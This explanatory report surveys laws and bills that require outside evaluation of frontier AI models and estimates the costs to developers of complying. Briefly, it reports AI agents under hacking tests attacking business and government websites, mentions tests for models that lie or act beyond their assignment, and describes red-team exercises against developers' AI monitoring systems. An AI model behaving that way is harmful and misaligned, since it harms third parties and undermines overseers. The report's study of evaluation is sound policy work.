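# The costs of mandatory external model evaluation for frontier AI developers

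## What is mandatory external evaluation, and who has to undergo it?

Mandatory external evaluation is a legal requirement that an AI company have outsiders assess its models or how it manages their risks. It applies to frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability available, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Until recently, these companies decided whether to have an external evaluation. The European Union now has rules in force, Illinois has enacted a law requiring annual audits starting in 2028, and bills are pending elsewhere in the United States.

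The case for requiring external evaluation starts from outsiders' lack of information. Most of what they would want to know about a frontier model (how the company tested it, what its safeguards failed to stop, who approved the release) is held inside the company, and some of it should stay confidential. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publishing more documents cannot solve this problem, but that independent experts with access to the confidential material can, much as financial auditors do for company accounts. Events in 2026 gave legislators a more immediate reason to act. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that AI agents being tested for their hacking ability attacked business and government websites, and that the heads of leading companies then committed to outside evaluation.

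### Testing a model, auditing a company, working inside it

A model evaluation tests the AI model itself by giving it questions or scenarios and analysing its responses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains that some tests measure what the model can do, for instance in hacking or biology, and others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned. Testing takes computing power and scarce experts. It also requires a nearly final model, so the work falls in the last weeks before release. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

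An audit checks a company's claims and practices against a stated standard. In most of the American proposals, the company writes that standard itself, in a published "frontier AI framework" that sets out how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risk. If the framework commits the company to testing for biological-weapons capability before every release, the auditor asks for proof that the tests took place and may never examine the model itself. The costs come from interviews, records, legal review and the time employees spend reconstructing decisions from months ago. But an annual audit can be scheduled away from any launch.

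Brundage and colleagues use "audit" more broadly, to cover a company's systems, computing hardware and governance, and they grade audits on four "AI Assurance Levels". At the first level, which they regard as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. The second involves more non-public information and a view of the whole company. The third and fourth are not yet technically feasible, but at the fourth, auditors could rule out material deception by the company. The cost of an "annual audit" required by statute could therefore range from modest to very high, depending on the depth regulators choose.

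An embedded evaluator works inside the company for a period, with access to internal systems and staff. Anthropic announced the field's first such partnership in mid-September 2026, with the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators will have employee-like access. Developers may worry less about the fee than about confidentiality, since embedded evaluators routinely come across unreleased models and research plans.

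Each of these arrangements has a direct cost, which is the money and working hours spent carrying it out, such as the auditor's fee. Each also has an indirect cost, which is whatever the company forgoes, risks or does differently because of the evaluation. For example, one bill in Congress would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days with a model before its release, with a possible 30-day extension. Even if the NSA charged nothing for the review, the developer could lose a month of sales, or two months with the extension.

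### The rules at a glance

The table shows the legal position in early December 2026. Very little of it is binding yet, so the evidence on who must do what comes mostly from legal texts and press reports, and there is hardly any record of how the rules work in practice.

| Measure | Who it covers | Outside assessment | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (presumption: over 10²⁵ training operations) | External model evaluation for signatories of the Code, with exceptions; the Commission may also evaluate | In force; Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
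| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers within the state's threshold | Annual independent audit | Enacted; audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Chiefly the assessors | Framework for verification organizations; register of auditors | Signed September 2026 |
| California expert report | AI companies, with a focus on powerful models | Independent testing at every stage | Recommendation, 18 November 2026 |
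| New York S. 10373 | Large frontier developers | Annual third-party verification | Bill, introduced May 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Large and very large frontier developers | Annual audit; for the very large, ongoing assessment as well | Bill, under revision |
| American AI Security Act | Developers of covered models | NSA review before release | Bill, introduced November 2026 |
| White House Accord | Six signatory companies | Work with an outside auditor or evaluator | Voluntary |

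### The European Union

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has applied to providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. It places heavier duties on providers of models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the main American federal bill. Providers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate models trained with less computation. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, but does not require them to hire outside evaluators. NPR describes third-party evaluation under the Act as a recommendation.

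Independent experts drafted the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the AI Act, while one that doesn't has to show compliance some other way. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter commits signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators on top of their own testing, with two exceptions. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one whose risks the company already understands and has found acceptable. The second covers a company that searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.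 This second exception could matter a good deal, because there are few evaluators. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that has promoted legislation on independent verification, estimated that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide.

The Commission's own power to evaluate models is harder to avoid. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may use this power when the documents it has requested are not enough to establish whether a provider complies, or when it is investigating a systemic risk. It can ask for access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Providers can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can budget for an evaluator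 it hires under the Code, but it has much less control over the timing or scope of an evaluation that the Commission starts.

### Illinois, California and New York

Illinois has gone furthest among the states, as SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. NPR reported in the autumn of 2026 that no law mandated third-party evaluation. That is fair if it refers only to duties already in effect in the United States, but it omits the Illinois statute. The law has produced no data on cost because the first audits are still more than a year away.

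California's first step was a disclosure law, SB 53, in 2025. It lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to publish the evidence for it, and lets government bodies check their claims, an approach that GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further laws in September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private assessors that a government licenses or recognises to judge a developer's safety practices. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

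These laws establish a profession of assessors. Newsom separately asked four experts to consider whether developers should have to use them. Their questions included whether to require embedded evaluators at the most advanced companies and whether to set a standard for an adequate audit.

The resulting report came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it proposes that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment. The governor's office described mandatory, ongoing third-party oversight as new, which suggests that the September laws had not imposed it. Testing during training would go well beyond an annual paperwork check.

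Some details of the experts' proposals would directly affect costs. The experts want the state to license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, as CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported. They also propose a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors, to fund CalCompute, a public cloud-computing initiative. None of this has legal force, and legislators can't introduce bills to enact it until they return to Sacramento on 7 December.

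The cost of a Californian mandate would depend partly on how seriously companies took it. The report aims for accurate risk assessment rather than "regulatory theater", as the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) puts it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assembly member behind AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that strong legal requirements can prevent testing for show. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, fears that organisations assessed only because the law requires it tend to do the minimum. If he is right, a badly drafted mandate would cost companies little but do little to make risk assessment more accurate.

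The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) is a narrower proposal that would require large frontier developers to hire a third-party verifier every year. The verifier would report on whether the developer had followed its own framework, check the developer's redactions, and look for public statements about catastrophic risk that conflict with the findings. Developers could choose any verifier with which they had no mutual financial stake until 1 January 2029, when they would be limited to verifiers accredited by the state. Civil penalties would run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

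### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American text is H.R. 9925, a federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the bill's purpose as creating a single national framework with duties that increase with the developer's size.

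The lowest tier covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These developers must publish a report on each new model, including the extent to which they used third parties to assess it, but they do not have to hire an assessor.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a "large" developer as one that, together with its affiliates, has both had gross revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Development spending includes security and evaluation, so money spent on testing would count towards the spending threshold.

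Large developers would have to hire an independent auditor every year. The first audit would be due one year after enactment or 90 days after the company first qualified as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor would have to report on whether the company has substantially complied with its own framework and assess its internal controls. The developer would pay for the audit but could not tie payment to the result, and neither side could hold a financial interest in the other. Auditors would get access to records, staff and systems, though the developer could require them to conduct the review on its premises and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Large developers would also pay a registration fee to cover the government's cost of running the register.

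The framework must explain how the developer uses a third party to assess the danger that a model will cross its risk thresholds, and how well the mitigations work. The audit clause does not explicitly require model testing, but an auditor checking compliance with the framework would check, among other things, whether that assessment took place. The amount of testing would depend on the minimum requirements that a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write.

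Very large developers would also need a licensed IVO. Its task is harder than the auditor's, because a company can faithfully follow a poor framework. The IVO would have to judge whether the framework, governance and mitigations achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The IVO would report at least every six months. After each report, the developer would have 14 days to describe its corrective actions, and the IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on them. The developer would also have to submit its own report to the government within 30 days of receiving the assessment. New information could trigger extra reports, and the Under Secretary could order further assessments at any time.

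Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it, so a company in the top tier would face at least three outside reports a year: one audit and two IVO assessments. Each violation could cost up to $1 million per day. The IVO duty would start later than the audit duty, one year after the government first licenses an IVO with room for a client. The licensing rules have to be in place before that first license.

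The FRONTIER Act's prospects are uncertain. It had 11 co-sponsors by 18 November, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026). Trahan has since been reworking it and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Even bills that clear committee can stall. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) notes that the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December.

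The two versions of the bill treat state laws differently, which affects how many audits a company would have to undergo. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on auditing and independent verification, so a developer would answer mainly to one federal regime. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the Illinois, New York and California statutes as the targets. Trahan's revised outline of 19 November would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A developer might then have to undergo both a federal audit and a stricter state one, unless regulators agreed to accept the same report.

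A rival approach is for the government to evaluate models itself. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release and again after substantial modifications. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model, but they could release it if the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer says the bill doesn't rely on private evaluators because they lack the capacity and the security clearances.

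### What remains voluntary

Most external evaluation so far has been voluntary. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement and has no legal power to require testing. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance.

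The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a pledge to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices.

Companies can set the terms of voluntary evaluations, so these evaluations are a limited guide to what a mandate would cost. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before release. It reduced the scope of its work to fit but received only four days, according to the disclosure that NPR describes. AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher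 who now leads the AI Futures Project, attributes the rush to the companies' bargaining power and wants the law to require evaluations and set how extensive they must be. Such a mandate would cost developers more than the four-day evaluation did.

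## How is the cost of complying measured?

Nobody has yet measured what a mandatory external evaluation costs a frontier developer, because few if any have taken place under a binding rule. The available figures are forecasts that governments and think tanks made before the rules took effect. Most estimate the cost of a related duty, such as filing reports with an agency or assessing privacy risks. Almost all multiply hours of work by an hourly wage. The results differ because the forecasts include different tasks, use different wages and rely on different guesses about how much of the work the company would have done anyway.

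### The Standard Cost Model

Governments price paperwork with a formula called the Standard Cost Model. The EU version appears in the European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025), the manual that Commission officials follow when they assess a proposed law. The price of an obligation is the hours it takes multiplied by the cost of an hour's work. The quantity is the number of businesses multiplied by the number of times a year each must do it. Officials multiply price by quantity for every new obligation, add up the results and subtract the same sum for any obligations that the law removes:

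Administrative cost = Σ (hours × hourly cost × businesses × frequency) for new obligations − the same sum for removed obligations

The hourly cost is gross pay plus overheads such as premises and equipment, which officials set at 25% by default. When companies contract the task out, officials use the contractor's average charge.

Developers would bear some of that cost even without the law. The Commission calls this part "business as usual" and subtracts it to get the incremental cost. Suppose a law required five developers to file an evaluation report twice a year, each report took 400 hours, and an hour cost €125 including overheads. The administrative cost would be 5 × 2 × 400 × €125, or €500,000 a year. If the developers would have done 60% of that work anyway, the law would add €200,000 a year, or €40,000 per company. If they would have done 80%, it would add €100,000.

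The estimate depends heavily on the business-as-usual share, which is also the least reliable input. The European Commission (2009) told its officials to express this share as a single percentage, based on expert judgement or interviews with businesses. Frontier developers already test their own models, so the share could be large, but it is hard to establish because the same test often serves both research and compliance.

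The formula was designed for rules that cover thousands of similar firms. Officials estimate the hours that a "normally efficient" business would need by discarding obvious outliers and taking the median or average of the rest. They also assume that every business complies in full. If a rule covers six developers, there may be no typical company among them, and discarding one outlier excludes a sixth of the developers covered.

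A more serious limitation is that the formula covers only administrative work. This includes keeping records, meeting an auditor and cooperating with an audit by public authorities or their appointees. But the Commission's manual excludes the cost of tests that a product must undergo to get an authorisation or certificate. The AI Act provides for no certificate for general-purpose models, so the exclusion doesn't strictly apply to model evaluation, but the same reasoning would still place the testing itself outside the formula. An official who relied on the Standard Cost Model alone would therefore estimate the cost of an audit's interviews and records fairly well but miss the cost of the computing and expert labour needed to test a model.

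Estimates of compliance costs also tend to leave out delay. The manual classes waiting time as a "hassle cost", a category that officials mostly leave unanalysed because it has no clear definition. A developer's lost sales would not count as "indirect costs" either, because the Commission uses that term only for costs to customers, suppliers and others whom the law does not target. The UK government's estimates of administrative burdens combine wage data with an uplift for non-wage costs, and also leave out second-order effects such as changes in behaviour or a "cooling effect" on business.

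In an academic critique of the Standard Cost Model, Torriti argues that the model could push the EU's "better regulation" programme towards deregulation. The worry has some basis, because the formula has no term for benefits, so removing an audit requirement always registers as a saving, regardless of what the audits found. The Commission's manual tells officials to assess benefits separately, but a single cost figure is easier to quote than a discussion of avoided catastrophes.

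### Building an estimate from the bottom up

A bottom-up estimate applies the same arithmetic to everything a rule requires, including the testing. The analyst lists each requirement, estimates the staff time, equipment and outside services it takes, subtracts what companies would have spent anyway, and adds up the rest. For external evaluation, the list would include the evaluator's fee, the employees who support the evaluator, computing and any secure facilities. Under the Commission's manual, analysts also consider whether costs will change over the life of the law, for instance because companies get faster with practice.

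This method lets readers see and change each input, but the estimate leaves out any cost that isn't on the list. The European Commission also cautions that a top-down estimate may work better where companies start from very different positions or can comply in different ways. Both are true of frontier developers, some of which have worked with outside evaluators for years.

*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis*, published in December 2023 by the AI policy nonprofit The Future Society, applied the method to general-purpose AI models while the EU institutions were still negotiating the Act. The paper's figures are not current prices, but it sets out its assumptions in enough detail for anyone to repeat the calculation.

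The estimate varies with the amount of computation used to train the model, measured in FLOP. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point, and 10²⁴ FLOP is a trillion trillion of these calculations. The Future Society estimated that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was trained with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It listed no private company's model above 10²⁶ FLOP, so its figures for that size were for a model that did not yet exist.

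It calculated the expected cost of external evaluation as follows:

Expected cost = number of attempts × (expert days × daily rate + developer's own staff + flat fee)

The outside experts charge $3,000 a day and work ten days for each month of evaluation. The developer assigns one full-time and one half-time employee to support them. The full-time employee is a lawyer or operations officer paid €200,000 a year. The half-time employee is a research scientist or red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses), paid half of a €424,906 full-time salary taken from an Anthropic job advertisement. The two employees together cost about €34,400 a month. The evaluation company also charges a flat €30,000 for its support costs.

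If a model fails its evaluation, the developer pays for another. The Future Society put the chance of failure at 10% for a 10²⁴ model and 90% for a 10²⁶ model, and assumed that the second attempt always succeeds. That gives 1.1 and 1.9 expected attempts, respectively. The table reproduces the calculation at about $1.09 to the euro, the exchange rate implied by the published totals.

| | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
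|---|---|---|
| Length of one attempt | 1 month | 3 months |
| Outside experts | €27,600 | €82,800 |
| Developer's own staff | €34,400 | €103,100 |
| Flat fee | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| Cost of one attempt | €92,000 | €215,900 |
| Expected attempts | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Expected cost | about €101,000 | about €410,000 |

The developer's staff are the largest item in both columns. For the 10²⁶ model, they account for 48% of the cost of each attempt, compared with 38% for the outside experts. A company that counted only its evaluator's invoices would miss nearly half the cost, even on this short list of items.

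External evaluation was only one part of compliance in the draft law. The Future Society also counted further internal evaluations, at €362,500 for the smaller model and about €644,000 for the larger, and a flat €360,000 for technical documentation and a quality management system. The total was about €824,000 for a 10²⁴ model and €1.41 million for a 10²⁶ model, or 1.34% and 0.07% of the investment needed to build each. (The 1.34% figure is exact only if the investment includes the compliance cost. Otherwise it is 1.36%.) The percentage falls because the assumed investment grows from €61 million to €2 billion, while the compliance cost less than doubles.

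### How well does the 2023 estimate hold up?

The percentage stays low even if costs are much higher. If every attempt at evaluating a 10²⁶ model had a 90% chance of failure, instead of only the first, the developer would need ten attempts on average. Total compliance would then cost about €3.2 million, or 0.16% of the investment.

Ten attempts of three months each would also take two and a half years. Even on The Future Society's assumptions, 1.9 attempts would take nearly six months, and the calculation doesn't include the cost of that time. Some of the evaluation could run while the company was still developing the model, so the delay might be shorter than six months. But if the evaluation delayed the release at all, the lost sales could easily exceed the €410,000.

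The Future Society's calculation also omits the direct costs of the computing needed to run the tests and the security work needed to let outsiders use an unreleased model safely. Its daily rate and flat fee might cover some of these costs for the evaluator, but nothing in the calculation covers them for the developer.

The choice of denominator also makes the percentages look small. The Future Society charges the full purchase price of the chips and other hardware to a single model, on the grounds that capital is what limits developers. But a company can use the same hardware for several models. If it trained five, the investment per 10²⁶ model would fall to about €440 million, and the cost of compliance would rise to roughly 0.3% of that investment, which is still small but more than four times the published share.

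The Future Society based its evaluation prices partly on those in other industries, because AI evaluation had no proper market. Academics and nonprofits did most external evaluation of AI models in 2023, and The Future Society acknowledged that their charges were a poor guide to market prices. It based the flat fee on the price of safety approvals for other products, which ranged from €4,500 for low-voltage electrical equipment to €55,000 for construction products. It expected AI evaluation to become similarly systematic. If each new model instead requires new tests, a fee based on approvals for electrical equipment will be too low.

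The estimate priced Article 28b of the European Parliament's June 2023 text, which required model evaluation "with the involvement of independent experts". The Future Society treated that article as an upper bound because it was the most demanding version under negotiation. The final Act took a different form, and the detail moved into the Code of Practice, which kept external evaluation despite earlier discussions about removing it, mentioned by DLA Piper (2025). A ceiling calculated for Article 28b may therefore not apply to the Code.

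The Future Society also had a position to defend, since it used the result to recommend stricter binding rules than those under negotiation and said it had "great confidence" that they would not hinder innovation. Its omissions therefore need careful checking, but it did not simply choose low numbers. It used San Francisco salaries, which it put at two to three times European ones, and assumed five extra employees for internal evaluation on top of developers' existing teams. Its evidence supports the conclusion that the fees and staff time for a few months of outside testing are small next to the cost of building a frontier model, but not the broader claim that mandatory evaluation costs developers almost nothing.

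### Asking the companies

An estimator can ask the people who will do the work how many hours it will take, rather than guess. The Commission usually gets the hours in its estimates from surveys and interviews, and The Future Society also interviewed experts from AI companies and evaluation organisations. Companies know things that outsiders do not, such as how many people have to approve the release of a confidential document. But a company that opposes a rule can help its case by giving a high figure, and when the rule covers only a handful of companies, there are few other answers to check it against.

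The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a reporting rule under President Biden that shows why the cost per company is hard to estimate. Companies with sufficiently advanced models or computing clusters would have had to report to BIS every quarter and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. BIS estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year in total, across "between zero and 15 companies". In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) divided this total by 15 to get 333 hours per company. With only five companies, it would be 1,000 hours each.

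Industry groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce and the technology associations TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, told BIS that 5,000 hours was far too low. Rinehart also cites an estimate of $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company from Peko Wan, the chief executive of Pundi X. Even the lower figure would come to about $1,700 an hour over 333 hours, so Wan must have had much more work in mind than BIS did. But Pundi X helps shops accept cryptocurrency payments, so her figure is an outsider's guess about frontier developers and should carry less weight than a timesheet from one of them would.

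### Official impact statements

Governments often publish a cost estimate with a proposed rule, but it can be less precise than its official status suggests. California commissioned one for its privacy regulations, which require businesses to assess the risks of certain uses of personal data. The economists spoke to people in the industry and estimated that each business would spend 120 hours in the first year. At $56.40 an hour, that came to $6,768. They expected later years to cost 15% to 30% as much, since businesses would mostly be updating earlier assessments.

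The wage is the simple average of hourly pay for office support ($25.91), compliance officers ($42.67) and lawyers ($100.61). This may be reasonable for a privacy assessment at an ordinary company. The research scientist in The Future Society's calculation would cost about $220 an hour over a 2,080-hour working year, nearly four times that average. Rinehart points out that many small businesses would also have to hire consultants, at about $148 an hour, which would raise the cost to $17,760.

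The assumption about later years applies even less well to frontier developers. A business that processes the same data every year can reuse most of last year's assessment, while a frontier developer releases new models with new abilities, and each model may need fresh testing. An annual audit of the company's procedures probably gets cheaper with practice, but there is no good reason to expect the same savings for model evaluation.

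Statewide totals can also mislead, because they don't show how much each company pays. California's economists estimated first-year costs of $89 million, $177 million or $354 million, depending on whether the rule covered a quarter, half or all of the 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law. Those totals are large because they add up small costs across thousands of businesses. A frontier evaluation mandate might cover only a dozen companies, so the statewide total would look modest even though each company's costs would be much larger.

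Legislative committees also estimate costs, but they usually leave out the developer's. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) analyzed a version of the bill that would have required annual third-party audits from 2030. It estimated that the bill would cost the state's Department of Justice $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff positions and outside consultants. It also noted that a courtroom costs about $1,000 an hour to run, but gave no figure for what an audit would cost the audited company.

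The analysis left out developers' costs by design. Anna Caballero, who chairs the equivalent committee in the state Senate, explained in a hearing transcribed by CalMatters that her committee looks at what a bill will cost the state to implement. The enacted version of SB 53 does not require an annual audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The Californian legislature therefore considered an audit mandate and dropped it without the analysis estimating its cost to developers.

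The same gap appears in the legislative records for SB 813, the law on independent verification organizations. An early version would have had the Department of Justice designate the private assessors. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described the department's likely costs as "unknown, potentially significant".

States can still pass their costs on to developers through fees. In January 2026, the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) and the state's Director of Finance reviewed a proposed ballot initiative to create an AI safety commission that would review companies' safety plans, conduct audits and certify independent evaluators. The two offices put the state's costs in the "tens of millions of dollars annually" and expected companies to cover them through fees, assessments and penalties. The annual assessment could reach 0.5% of a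 company's revenue in California. A company with $1 billion of such revenue could owe $5 million a year, more than three times The Future Society's estimate of the total compliance cost for a 10²⁶ model.

That charge would pay for a whole regulator, not just evaluation, so it isn't a price for evaluation. It does show how much an estimate can miss by counting only the work done inside the company. The two offices did not estimate the cost of that internal work. They said only that companies might change their research or investment decisions in response, which could affect tax revenue, but that this was uncertain.

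The European Commission's more recent figures measure savings from simplifying rules. Its *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) claims that a package of measures covering AI, cybersecurity and data could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. eeNews Europe reported that €225 million a year of the savings would come from simpler documentation for smaller companies. Neither figure isolates the external evaluation of frontier models, so the €5 billion is not evidence of what evaluation costs.

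Official estimates are also unreliable for the costs they do cover. In 2018, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 estimates of paperwork burden. Rinehart reports that in 76 of them, agencies never converted the hours into dollars. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Agencies often relied on their analysts' personal judgement and had few ways to check the estimates once a rule was in effect. Errors this large in both directions are a reason to use wide ranges, but they don't show that official figures are always too low.

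### Asking language models

Rinehart tried to avoid the weaknesses of official estimates by asking three AI chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, to play a compliance officer at a company subject to a new rule. Each estimated the hours needed in the first year and in each later year. He applied this method to California's privacy risk assessments, its rules on automated decisions about consumers, and the BIS reporting rule. None of the three requires external evaluation of a frontier model, though the BIS rule covers the most similar companies.

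| Hours per company | Official | Claude and Grok | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy risk assessment, first year | 120 | 400–580 | 90–250 |
| Privacy risk assessment, later years | 18–36 | 150–240 | 40–150 |
| Automated decisions, first year | 240–360 | 450–730 | 80–300 |
| BIS reporting, first year | 333 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) | 280 |

Rinehart concludes that the language models "consistently" predicted higher costs than officials did, and that officials may be systematically underestimating the burden. The pattern is fairly clear for later years of the two privacy rules, but not for the first year, because ChatGPT's estimate for the BIS rule was below the official one, as were most or all of its estimates for automated decisions, depending on which end of the official range one uses. Grok's estimate for the BIS rule was only 14% above the government's.

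When the chatbots did give higher figures, it was most likely because they listed more tasks. Grok worked through the individual requirements in the rules, and Claude added detailed categories for training staff and for technical evaluation. ChatGPT used fewer categories and generally produced the lowest totals. The longer lists may mean that officials overlook part of the work, as Rinehart believes, but they could equally mean that chatbots asked for a compliance plan write thorough ones, including steps that a real company would skip or combine.

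The prompt may also have raised the totals. By Rinehart's account, he asked how many hours compliance would take, but not how many of those hours the company would have spent anyway. For a frontier developer with its own safety team, that number could be large. The chatbots also assumed that the work would shrink less after the first year. Claude and Grok estimated that privacy assessments in later years would take roughly 40% as much work as in the first, compared with 15% to 30% in the official estimate. The chatbots' assumption may be more accurate for a company that keeps releasing new models, but there is no way to tell from the experiment.

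Rinehart's long-run totals need more caution than the hours. Using the official inputs, he estimates that ten years of privacy risk assessments would cost $4 billion to $7 billion. But those inputs, $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year, add up to at most $765 million, even before discounting. The published totals are therefore about nine times too high, and the billions he derives from the chatbots' hours are similarly doubtful.

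Rinehart calls all the estimates "heroic" and presents the chatbots as a "gut check". The chatbots could help draw up a list of tasks for a human analyst to price. To test whether their estimates of hours are accurate, someone would have to run the same prompts on a rule that companies already follow and compare the answers with the hours those companies recorded.

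## What do the evaluators and their tests cost?

The best evidence on the price of an evaluation comes from researchers who tested AI models without being legally required to and published what they spent. Most of them measured ability in mathematics, coding or research, but their figures still show which costs are large. Specialist labour is probably the largest cost of a long evaluation. Computing often costs less, but it can now cost thousands or tens of thousands of dollars for a single test, and the newest models are the most expensive to test.

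### Specialist labour

Evaluators need staff who can build tests, get a model to perform at its best and recognise a misleading result. Many such people could work for the developers instead. Elizabeth Barnes of METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR competes directly with frontier labs for staff, and that rising pay at those labs limits its hiring. She was asking for donations, so she had a reason to stress the problem.

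Suppose six assessors spend four months on one developer, and each costs $500,000 a year:

6 assessors × 4/12 of a year × $500,000 = $1.0 million

That total excludes computing costs and is proportional to the assumed salary. At the $3,000 a day that The Future Society assumed, the same roughly 500 working days would cost $1.5 million. Some evaluators are much cheaper. Founders Pledge, which directs charitable donations, granted the nonprofit Apart Research $200,000 for a team to spend six months running manipulation tests for the EU's AI Office. That grant would pay one person earning $500,000 a year for less than five months.

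The scope of an evaluation affects its cost more than the evaluators' salary does. In one exercise listed by METR, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. In another, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring. At the assumed salary, three weeks of work costs about $29,000 per person, not counting preparation or review. Either exercise could count as an external evaluation, and so could the four-month project, which would cost 17 to 35 times as much.

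### From question sets to agents

Computing is easier to price because companies that sell access to AI models charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. In 2022, Stanford researchers released HELM, a collection of 42 test scenarios for language models. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, gives the costs from the original paper. Access fees ranged from $85 to $10,926 per model. Open models, which the researchers could run themselves, needed 540 to 4,200 GPU-hours each (hours of use of one AI chip). The whole project covered 30 models and cost roughly $100,000.

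Perlitz and colleagues later showed that HELM could produce nearly the same ranking of models with 100 to 200 times less computing, because a small share of the questions accounts for most of the differences between models. The savings might be smaller in a mandatory evaluation, since safety evaluators usually have to determine whether a particular model can do something dangerous, which is harder than ranking models. But a set of questions with short answers is still cheap to run.

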